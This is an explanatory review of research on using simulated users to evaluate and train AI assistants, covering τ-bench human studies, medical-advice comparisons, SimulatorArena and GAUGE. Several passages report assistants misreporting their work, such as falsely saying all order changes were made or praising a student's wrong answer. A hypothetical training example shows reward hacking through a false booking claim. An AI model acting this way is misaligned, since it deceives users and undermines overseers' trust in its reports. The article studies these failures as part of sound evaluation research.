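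Jain and Sandhu found little evidence that success rates are high because simulated users volunteer too much. When a simulated user disclosed information before the assistant asked, success was on average only 4 points lower than in other conversations with the same simulator in the same domain. When the user departed from its goal, success was 52 points lower. In successful conversations, the assistant made about one fewer tool call when the user disclosed information early. The tasks with and without a given fault were not the same, so these differences don't isolate its effect. They do suggest that departing from the goal matters more than early disclosure when a program grades these tasks by comparing databases, because that check doesn't score how well the assistant asks questions.

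None of these comparisons shows which simulator gives the right success rate. That takes people.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

For the human part of their study, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks. They ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). In one task at the 0% level, a customer wants to exchange a 500 ml water bottle for a 1,000 ml one. In one at the 100% level, a customer wants the cheapest available desk lamp and a refund of the difference.

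Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, except one, for which they found only 22. Six groups were in the United States, split by dialect and age, and the other three were adults aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks, two from the harder half and two from the easier half, with GPT-4o again as the assistant. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions and asked participants to converse as they normally would. They published the study in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026.

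The assistant succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with participants in the United States. On the same 18 tasks, its success rate with simulated customers was 50% because the researchers had picked equal numbers of tasks at each level. The averages are close because large differences at individual levels cancel out.

### Calibration error

To keep such differences from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues compare the rates level by level. They adapt expected calibration error, a measure of whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level, then

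$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

The error is zero if the rates match at every level. The two largest gaps were at the 0% and 60% levels.

| Level | Simulated users | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

With equal weights, the calibration error for these two levels is (30.8 + 21.0)/2 = 25.9 points. Over all six levels it is 15.1.

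Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate the assistant on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. If the six difficulty levels count equally, their averages show an overestimate at every level except the hardest. The average absolute gap is 15.1 points, so the absolute gaps add up to about 91 points. The assistant's average success rate was 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated users, so the signed gaps add up to about −29 points. For both totals to be right, the levels where the assistant did better with people must contribute about 31 points, and the hardest level alone accounts for that. At the other five levels, the assistant did worse with people than with simulated users, by about 12 points on average.

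### How much of the gap is chance?

The result at the hardest level is less secure, because a task's level is based on only five conversations. An assistant that completes a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). GPT-4o therefore probably failed some of the tasks at the 0% level by chance, and its success rate on those would rise in a new set of conversations, whoever played the customer, because of regression to the mean.

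A simple model gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose that before the five runs every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely for a task. After $k$ successes, the expected success rate in new conversations with the same simulator is

$$\frac{k+1}{5+2}$$

For the 0% level this gives 1/7, or 14%, so regression to the mean could explain nearly half of the 30.8 points. For the 60% level it gives 4/7, or 57%, which explains only 3 of the 21 points. Regression may not explain even those 3 points, because GPT-4o succeeded in about 68% of all retail tasks, and regression towards that average would raise the 60% level. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is therefore the more reliable finding, although it depends on three tasks, and one unusual task could shift it considerably.

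The model's expected shifts average 8.6 points over all six levels. Even a simulator that behaved exactly like people would have had a calibration error of roughly 9 in this design, so the measured 15.1 should be compared with that rather than with zero. This is easy to fix by sorting the tasks with one set of simulated runs and then comparing people with a fresh set.

Chance could also explain the result of a follow-up test, in which Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to limit polite phrases and ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven tasks moved to a different level, which they take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. Under the same simple model, about 11 of the 18 tasks would move in a second set of five runs even if the prompt stayed the same.

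The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to judge who was at fault. In the conversations with people, the user alone was responsible for 62% of failures and the assistant alone for 24%. With simulated users, the figures were 40% and 49%. Some of the failures with people occurred because participants misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Real customers also forget things and express themselves badly, but they don't work from written instructions about what they want, so the success rate with participants may be somewhat lower than it would be with real customers.

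### Differences between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues split the US participants into White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants described their own dialect, and the researchers left out those who reported a mixture.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
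| aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Every group had the same difficulty levels, so the way the researchers set them can't explain the difference between the dialect groups. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the Standard American English group. Among people aged 55 and over, the ratio was about 3.5, but that estimate includes the group of only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

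The two columns partly reflect the same finding. The simulated rates were too high at most levels, so a group with which the assistant succeeds less often will tend to have a larger calibration error too. Dialect may not be the cause, or the only cause, because all the African American Vernacular English speakers in the sample were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White.

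A developer who tests with a single simulated user gets only one success rate. On these tasks that rate was 50%, which was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If one customer in five spoke African American Vernacular English, the overall rate would be about 48%, and the developer couldn't tell from it that the assistant fails six in ten of those customers.

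Checking how people write would not have revealed this either. The two groups wrote messages of nearly the same length (12.6 and 12.4 words), used polite words about equally often, and had conversations of about the same length. Yet the assistant took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 25% of conversations with the first group and 39% with the second. A simulator could match both groups' writing on these measures and still miss the difference in the assistant's errors, which affects customers.

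To represent other users, the researchers gave the simulator a typical first name and a home city. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. Even the improvement for India is doubtful. With an Indian name, simulated success on the 18 tasks rose from 50% to 55.6%, further from the Indian participants' 46.2%. The calibration error could still fall because the researchers sorted the tasks into new levels after each change of prompt.

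### All 165 tasks with a newer assistant

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across all the retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant, and found a success rate of 63.6%. When general-purpose models played the customer instead, most gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%. At 77.8%, the assistant fails in 22.2% of conversations rather than 36.4%, so a developer would see about 40% fewer failures than with people.

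All four models trained to simulate users or write like people, including UserLM-8b, gave success rates below 63.6%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute all four low rates to the same trouble with complicated instructions. A simulator could come close to the human success rate by being too helpful in some tasks and confused in others, so a similar rate is weak evidence by itself that the simulator behaves like people.

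Their calibration error is less exposed to regression to the mean because they sorted tasks into five difficulty levels by average success across all 31 simulators, each of which ran every task three times. The error between groups of people was 8.1 points. It was also 8.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o, 17.2 for GPT-5.1 and 33.9 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Close calibration did not require human-like behaviour, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 on the researchers' overall index of similarity to people, well below GPT-5.1's 73.5.

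Regression to the mean at the hardest level explains much of the disagreement between the two τ-bench studies. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated users underestimate the assistant on the hardest tasks, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues report that simulated users mostly make its work easier. At every other level, though, Seshadri and colleagues' participants also had less success than simulated users. Their larger calibration error for GPT-4o, 15.1 against 9.6, has several possible causes besides the five-run levels. Nearly half of their participants in the United States spoke African American Vernacular English, the group that the simulator represented worst, whereas 12% of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' participants were Black. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also discarded conversations in which participants had not played their part properly, and Seshadri and colleagues report no such screening.

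The two studies' success rates with human users can't be compared directly, because one is for GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks chosen to include many hard ones, and the other is for GPT-5.2 on the whole test.

A more recent comparison suggests a wider gap, but its simulated and human users may not have tested the same assistant. Phan and colleagues report success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial models as the customer, against 63.6% with people. Two small Qwen models with no training as users gave rates 15 to 16 points below the human rate, while every simulator trained for the purpose came within 10.3 points of it. The paper names GPT-5.5 as the assistant throughout, but 63.6% is also the human rate that Zhou, Sun and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from there, part of the 20-point gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better assistant. Comparing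 the simulators with each other is safer, but finding which comes closest to people requires a human rate for GPT-5.5.

### The same rate on different tasks

Overall success rates can match even when results on individual tasks differ. If an assistant completes 60 of 100 tasks with people and 60 with simulated users, the two sets may have as few as 20 tasks in common. A developer who fixes the failures found in simulation may therefore be fixing failures that don't occur with people.

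*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) measures both how far the overall success rates differ and whether each simulated conversation ends like the human conversation it is paired with. Some disagreement between paired conversations is unavoidable, because two people can get different results on the same task. Kantharuban and Mueller used 483 human conversations from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study and found that methods that ranked high for resembling people did not necessarily rank high for reproducing outcomes.

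Kantharuban and Mueller's own simulator, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into written instructions on how to behave. They report that it reproduces both overall rates and individual outcomes better than other persona methods. However, to replay a particular person, CUE first processes that person's complete conversation, including the assistant's replies. They acknowledge that their training can't guarantee that information about the outcome is removed. This again creates a risk of look-ahead bias, because the simulator may reproduce an ending that was partly revealed in its input.

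### Medical advice to the public

The largest gap comes from outside customer service. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written by doctors, to treat as their own. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain their symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses per group.

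Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. It had ten conversations per scenario with each of the three assistants, 300 in all, and answered the same two questions.

| | Chose the right care | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients with an assistant | 57.3% | 60.7% |
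| People with an assistant | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

Simulated patients were thus at least 13 points better at choosing care and 26 points better at naming a condition. Success here depends on the answer the user gives after the conversation, so it reflects the user's ability as well as the assistant's. Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge, and it probably had the same advantage over people as GPT-4 did in IQA-EVAL.

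The transcripts show where people had trouble. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The assistants still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many people left it out of their answer. The assistants suggested more than two conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were correct.

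Simulated patients' scores also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. For each assistant, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicts people's score on a scenario from the simulated patients' score. For choosing care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so a 10-point increase in the simulated patients' score predicted an increase of only 2 or 3 points in people's score. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no useful relationship.

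The slopes for choosing care are shallow partly because simulated patients varied so little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of assistant and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. If simulated scores run from 0 to 100 and human scores only from 20 to 70, the slope can't be much above 0.5, even if the scenarios rank in the same order on both. Each line is also fitted to only ten scenarios. But neither the lack of variation nor the small number of scenarios explains why simulated and human scores were unrelated for naming conditions, or why their averages differed.

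The researchers registered the human experiment in advance and added the simulations afterwards, so the comparison with simulated patients is exploratory. The assistants date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better with both kinds of user. People in the control group, who did not use the assistants, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people who did. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed this, and could have taken their 60.7% success rate as a reason to offer the assistant to the public.

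## Do the verdicts agree with human judgments?

For many tasks, nobody can write down the correct result in advance. A student can say whether a tutor explained a step clearly, and a writer can say whether a letter sounds right, but no program can check either. An evaluator who replaces these people with simulated users therefore needs the simulated users to give ratings close to those the people would have given, which is called verdict agreement.

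### 909 conversations with people

Dou and colleagues designed SimulatorArena to measure this agreement. They recruited 107 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Of these, 66 solved maths problems with an AI tutor and 75 wrote emails, blog posts or creative pieces with an AI assistant, so some did both. The nine assistants were models from around 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two small Phi-3 models. The participants held 450 tutoring conversations and 459 writing conversations, about 50 per assistant on each task.

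After each conversation, the person rated the interaction from 1 to 10. Students also submitted a final answer, and writers rated the finished document on the same scale. The researchers then left out 23 tutoring conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution in its first reply, most of them with Phi-3 models.

GPT-4o took each person's place and held a new conversation with the same assistant about the same problem or topic. A newer version of GPT-4o then rated the assistant by the criteria the people had used. The simulated user does not rate the assistant in this test, so it affects the verdict only through what it writes in the conversation.

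### From a conversation to a profile

Some of the simulated users had a profile, which GPT-4o extracted from the person's recorded conversation. For a student, GPT-4o listed the concepts that the solution requires and rated the student's grasp of each on four levels, from "knows well" to "not introduced". For a writer, GPT-4o first used five conversations to identify which preferences matter for that type of document, such as the greeting in an email, and then recorded this writer's preferences.

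The rest of the profile describes writing and interaction style, with 29 attributes for tutoring and 28 for writing. The researchers tested the parts of the profile separately and together, with and without a limit on message length. The simulated users agreed best with people when given only the interaction style for tutoring and the full profile for writing.

### Agreement over 27 groups

People use a ten-point scale differently, so Dou and colleagues adjusted each person's ratings for that person's average and spread. They then sorted the conversations into 27 groups of about 16, one for each pairing of the nine assistants with three difficulty levels or three document types. The main result is the rank correlation between the groups' average human and simulated ratings. The table also shows the correlations across single conversations and across the assistants' overall averages.

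| | Tutoring: single | Tutoring: 27 groups | Tutoring: 9 assistants | Writing: single | Writing: 27 groups | Writing: 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on style | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning before each message | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning and a length range | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Reasoning and the best profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

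Over the 27 groups, the best profile raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. For writing, a limit on message length alone did just as well, so much of the benefit there may come from keeping GPT-4o from writing 124 words at a time. In tutoring, the length limit accounts for less than a third of the gain.

The 0.77 and 0.70 are also the highest of eight versions with a profile, and Dou and colleagues chose them using the same conversations on which they report the result. The eight versions averaged 0.69 in tutoring and 0.64 in writing, which is a fairer guess at what a profile adds when the evaluator has to choose its contents beforehand. With only 27 groups, a measured correlation of 0.77 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.9.

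More humanlike messages did not guarantee better agreement with human judgments. Profiles with a length limit produced the messages most similar to people's, but in both tasks another version's ratings agreed better.

The 2026 comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues provides some independent support. In it, SimulatorArena's method ranked nine other assistants more accurately than five rival simulators did. It put 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the same order as a ranking from real users' reactions (Kendall's tau of 0.67).

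### Rater error and simulation error

A simulated rating can differ from a human one because the rater misjudges the conversation or because the simulated user has a different conversation than a person would. To test the rater alone, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the original human conversations. Across the 27 groups, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing.

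If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the correlations roughly multiply:

$$\rho_{\text{whole test}} \approx \rho_{\text{rater}} \times \rho_{\text{simulation}}$$

Dividing the result of the whole test by the rater's result gives an estimate for the simulation alone.

| What the rater judged | Human conversations | Simulated conversations | Simulation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring interaction | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
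| Writing interaction | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Finished document | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In tutoring, even a perfect simulator would raise agreement with human judgments only from 0.77 to 0.83, so a better rater would help more. In writing, most of the loss of agreement comes from simulating the conversation. The assistants' finished documents ranked in almost the same order of quality with simulated writers as with real ones, but how the assistants treated the writers along the way differed more.

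The estimate probably makes the simulator look worse than it is. When the rater reads a human conversation, it sees the same misunderstandings and lucky guesses that the person experienced. A new conversation would have different ones, even if another person took the simulator's place. To find out how much of the loss is due to the simulator, researchers would need a second group of people to work with the same assistants on the same tasks.

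### Why averages agree better than single verdicts

For single conversations, the best profiles reached correlations of only 0.36 in tutoring and 0.33 in writing. A simulated verdict on one conversation is therefore weak evidence of how satisfied the person behind the profile was. The average of 16 such verdicts can still be informative, because random errors tend to cancel out.

If $r$ is the correlation for single conversations and all errors are independent, and equally large for people and simulated users, the correlation for averages of $n$ conversations is

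$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

For tutoring, $r = 0.36$ and $n = 16$ give 0.90. The measured 0.77 is lower, which suggests that some errors don't cancel. For example, if simulated students consistently find one tutor clearer than real students do, averaging over more conversations won't remove that error.

People's ratings of the same assistant also vary widely. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of writers who had worked on the same topic with the same assistant. In 78.5% of these pairs, the two people rated the interaction differently, and in 41.9% their ratings were more than one point apart. Among 34 pairs of students with the same problem and tutor, 85.3% gave different ratings, and in 35.3% only one student got the right answer.

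People match each other's ratings so rarely that no simulator can be expected to match individual human ratings exactly. But exact agreement on a ten-point scale is a strict test, and 58.1% of the pairs of writers were within one point of each other. The percentages can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.33, because Dou and colleagues don't give the correlation between the two people in each pair. A simulator with a profile should in principle do better than a second person, since it has a description of the user whose rating it has to reproduce.

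### Assistants that are almost equally good

The simulated ratings were also poor at ranking the nine writing assistants. The highest rank correlation in the table is 0.37, and the best version that Dou and colleagues tried reached 0.47. People had rated seven of the assistants between 8.45 and 8.82, and only the Phi-3 models were clearly worse, at 7.45 and 5.92. With the full profile, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, was 0.93. The simulated users could identify the worst assistant but could not put the good ones in order. The good assistants' average human ratings are so close that a second study with people might not reproduce their order either.

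The same problem affects the later test of 18 assistants. On writing tasks, the simulated evaluation gave 17 of them average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, and gave Phi-3 medium 5.57. A developer can use such ratings to reject Phi-3 medium, but not to choose among the other 17.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured this weakness on a larger scale, with a program check as the standard instead of human ratings. Simulated customers talked to 25 assistants on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The assistants were 13 models, most of them run at two randomness settings. Claude Opus 4.8 then rated about 3,700 conversations from 1 to 7, acting as a supervisor who decides whether an assistant is safe to release. It was given the customer's goal and the assistant's tool calls.

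The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by success rate. When two assistants' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the rater preferred the worse one in 2 of 211 pairs. When the rates were closer, it preferred the worse one in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31% (95% interval 12% to 50%), where guessing would give 50%. Most of the success rates have a standard error of three or four points, so the ranking by success rate is also unreliable for these closer pairs, and the rater may have been right in some of the 27.

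However, developers usually have to judge close pairs, such as last month's assistant and a slightly changed version. Adding raters did not help, as the average of four models' ratings also favored the worse assistant in 27 of the 87 pairs. This is a reason for caution about the 2025 emotional-support test by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in which four models playing the user produced similar rankings, because similar rankings can all be wrong. Giving no verdict when the difference in ratings was within its sampling error did help. It reduced the share of wrong choices to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs without a verdict.

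A rater's bias toward models from its own family could also decide a close comparison. On the seven-point scale, Opus 4.8's ratings relative to GPT-5.5's were 0.75 points higher for Claude models than for other models. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as Opus favouring its own family, but the same number would result if GPT-5.5 rated Claude models too low. Both raters put the three OpenAI assistants at the top, while the program check ranked them third, seventh and ninth. Dou and colleagues found no such bias in their older raters. GPT-4o rated its own tutoring highest, but three of the other models they tried also rated GPT-4o's tutoring highest.

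### Ratings that are too generous

A developer who wants to know whether customers would use an assistant again needs more than a correct ranking. In the τ-bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people filled in a survey after talking to the assistant, and the simulated users answered the same questions.

The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose answers were about as close to people's as the average model's. It rated the assistant 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again. The question about seeming human had three possible answers, so the largest possible difference was two points, and GPT-5.1's error was more than half of that. The reuse question had five answers, so 0.83 was about a fifth of the possible range. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant 0.15 points lower than people did for completing the task.

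Part of the largest gap may arise because the website showed people some of the assistant's intermediate steps, such as searches. Some participants said this made the replies seem long-winded, which may have made the assistant seem less like a human employee. The question about reuse is harder for a simulated user, because GPT-5.1 will never have to return a parcel and has no other service to compare this one with.

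People talked to only one assistant in this study, so it can't show whether the generosity changes rankings. Simulated ratings also aren't always generous. In IQA-EVAL, from 2024, GPT-4 rated a weak question-answering assistant much lower than people had. An evaluator therefore can't correct simulated ratings by subtracting a fixed amount.

### When people and the program disagree

The participants' answers about task completion also provide a test of the program check. The program marked about 180 of the 495 τ-bench conversations as failures, but people called 70.6% of these, or roughly 127, successful. Of the conversations that passed, people called 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they called failed conversations successful at least as often as passed ones.

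Some of this disagreement may be about how to label an outcome rather than about what happened. The program passed 81% of the conversations in which people answered "No" because company policy had prevented the request, and many of those passes may have been correct. This explanation applies only if the 33% includes those conversations.

When people call a conversation successful but the program fails it, either verdict may be right. Participants couldn't see the final database, so they had to take the assistant's word for any change. In one τ²-bench task in the GAUGE study, a customer called Yusuf Rossi asks to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple, size S, with a V-neck. The assistant says both changes are complete and the customer leaves satisfied, but one pending order is unchanged. The program's verdict is right here, and a real customer would discover the mistake when the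 parcel arrived.

In other cases the customer is the better judge, for example when a different flight suits them just as well but the program accepts only the original choice, or when the expected result is faulty. The published figures don't show how many of the 127 conversations are of each kind, so neither verdict can be used to check the other. Researchers could find out by showing participants what the assistant had changed and asking them again.

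People's other ratings were no better at identifying failures. Their scores for efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were nearly the same whether the program had passed or failed the conversation, so even a simulated user that reproduced these scores perfectly would not show which orders were wrong.

### Satisfied readers, failed tasks

Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to read 150 conversations between simulated customers and an assistant and rate each from 1 to 7. The readers saw only the visible chat. They largely agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.85. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 matched their ratings about as well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83.

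The ratings nevertheless did not indicate whether the task had succeeded. The readers were satisfied with 40 conversations (a rating of 5 or more), and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150. Across the whole sample, satisfaction and success had a correlation of −0.15, which could be due to chance.

The instructions account for part of this result. Readers were told to rate how it felt to be served and warned that an assistant can feel great to use without solving the problem. They followed these instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that people would fail to judge success from a chat if they tried.

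The sample was also unusual. All 150 conversations came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under twelve configurations, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired. One of these cut off every conversation after six steps and never completed a task. The readers gave it 4.64 on average, compared with 4.15 for the standard configuration, perhaps because each reply was helpful until the conversation stopped. The simulated customers also had assigned temperaments, such as rude, anxious or distracted. Temperament can change how a conversation feels without changing its outcome, which weakens any link between the two.

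The people in SimulatorArena chose their own problems and talked to the tutors themselves, so their ratings are better evidence. Bodhwani and colleagues checked 31 of these tutoring conversations that students had rated 8 or higher and found a wrong result in 12 (39%). Among all the students in Dou and colleagues' data, about 34% gave a wrong final answer. If both studies count errors the same way, high ratings are again a poor guide to correctness, although 31 conversations are too few to rule out a moderate link between the two.

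In one of the 12, the problem is how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly works out 30 passes per player, which makes 330 in total, and then praises the student for answering 165. The student rates the tutor 10 out of 10.

A tutor can also be unpopular with students who get the right answers. Phi-3 medium had the second-lowest interaction rating, 5.67, but 78.8% of its students solved their problem, the highest share among the nine tutors. Since Phi-3 models tended to give solutions away, these students may have been right to rate the tutoring poorly. The correlation of 0.77 with students' ratings therefore shows only that the simulated evaluation reproduces those ratings, not the success rates.

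### Approval that the work does not deserve

Some simulated users approve work that the original user would probably have sent back. In the YouTube session that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed, the simulated user called both assistants' results "perfect". The image generator had failed for both, and one assistant drew a logo and a banner with code instead, while the other delivered only prompts for making them.

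A real customer would almost certainly notice whether there were two pictures or none. The simulator had access to information about the files in the workspace, so it didn't have to rely on what the assistant said. Its second "perfect" was not quite final approval, because in the same message it asked for the full details in a form it could use directly.

In another case, which is harder to judge, a user repeatedly asks for a business card as an "HD 8k" image, and the simulator's profile lists 8K resolution as a requirement. In the replay, the simulated user drops this requirement and approves an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, which has about one-sixteenth of the pixels in a standard 8K picture. The simulator broke its instructions, but it is less clear whether the real user would have objected, since many people write "8k" when they just want a sharp picture.

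More evidence and stricter questions can make undeserved approval less common. Besides the supervisor, Bodhwani and colleagues had models rate the τ²-bench conversations as an ordinary shopper, who sees only the chat and says how it felt. Across the 25 assistants, the failure rate was 40.2% for all conversations, 32.7% for those the shopper approved, and 20.0% for those the supervisor approved. If one successful and one failed conversation are picked at random, the supervisor rates the successful one higher 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The shopper does so 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

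Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a rater's reliability depends on the evidence it has and not on how capable the model is. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because the two raters also get different instructions. The supervisor has to judge whether the assistant followed policy and resolved the task, while the shopper is told to ignore what happened behind the scenes. Access to the evidence was also not always enough. In the T-shirt conversation, the supervisor could read all of the assistant's tool calls and gave it 7 out of 7, even though only 12 of the 13 expected calls were correct.

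## What happens when assistants are trained on these verdicts?

A developer can use verdicts to train an assistant as well as to measure it. The assistant talks with a simulated user, and a rater scores the conversation. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as a reward, which makes the assistant more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well.

In GRPO, a common version of the method, the assistant has several conversations from the same starting point. If conversation $i$ gets the reward $R_i$, its training signal is

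$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the replies in conversations with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those in conversations with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The updated assistant then has new conversations, and the cycle repeats many times.

Because the formula subtracts the mean, a rater that gives every conversation an extra point does no harm, but errors that favour a particular behaviour do. Suppose a restaurant is full and the simulated diner passes any assistant that reports a booking. In seven of eight conversations, the assistant says there is no table and gets 0. In the eighth, it falsely claims to have booked one and gets 1. The false claim is 0.875 above the average, and each honest reply is 0.125 below it. This error would affect one verdict in eight in a test, but in training it determines everything the assistant learns from these conversations,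 and the next round will contain more false claims.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states that an assistant optimised for a learned reward will inevitably exploit the reward's inaccuracies. A short training run may end before this happens, but further training makes it more likely.

The simulated user can also mislead training when the rater is accurate, because it determines which situations the assistant practises.

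### One assistant per simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues isolated this second problem in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained several copies of a small assistant, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and changed only the simulated user. Three of the simulators were language models told to role-play a user. The basic one had only a general intent and a few rules, the second started from a real person's opening message, and the third had a persona, such as an impatient user. They fine-tuned the fourth on the user's side of WildChat conversations, much as others had done for UserLM-8b.

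After at most five user messages, two other language models scored the conversation from 0 to 10. Unlike the assistant, they had access to the user's intent. The simulated user therefore affected the reward only through its messages.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one, and continued the conversation from it. The study included the initial assistant and two of the trained ones.

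| Comparison | Share of choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play over initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator over initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator over basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator by a moderate margin, while training with the basic role-player made no detectable difference. Participants described the preferred assistant as more personal and natural, but it lost some comparisons when they wanted short or strictly formatted replies. Since each conversation could contain replies from both assistants, the study doesn't show how people would have rated a whole conversation with either one.

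The other two role-players' assistants were tested only automatically. One test was WildBench, in which an assistant writes the last reply in each of 1,024 real conversations and three new judge models check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. In the other test, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with different simulators, including a second fine-tuned one that had not been used to train any of them. The last three columns of the table give the original judges' scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

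| Simulator in training | WildBench: requirements met | Score with basic role-play | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Score with second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real opening | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
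| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Training an assistant with the basic role-player raised its score by 20 points when tested with the same role-player, but people did not notice the improvement. That test also scored the assistant about the same as the one people preferred, at 88.5 and 88.7. Testing with a simulator that was not used in training reveals the difference between the two assistants.

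Even when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with the basic role-player still scored 12 points higher than the initial one, though people had no preference between the two. The judges supplied the training rewards, so the assistant may have learned to raise its scores in ways that writers don't care about. The tasks also differed. The simulated conversations covered many topics, while the participants only wrote documents.

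WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because its conversations come from WildChat, as does the simulator's training data. The study with people doesn't have this weakness. On WildBench, the advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not significant in maths or coding. The choice of simulator may matter less when an answer is either right or wrong.

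A larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator more than the role-player. When the fine-tuned simulator grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the WildBench score of the assistant trained with it rose from 60.7% to 64.8%. The assistant trained with the best role-player scored 57.7% when the role-player used the original 14-billion-parameter model and 59.2% when it used a newer 32-billion one. This second assistant also won 53.3% of its comparisons with one trained using a 14-billion model from the same newer family, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, although Suh and colleagues conclude that role-players do not benefit from scale.

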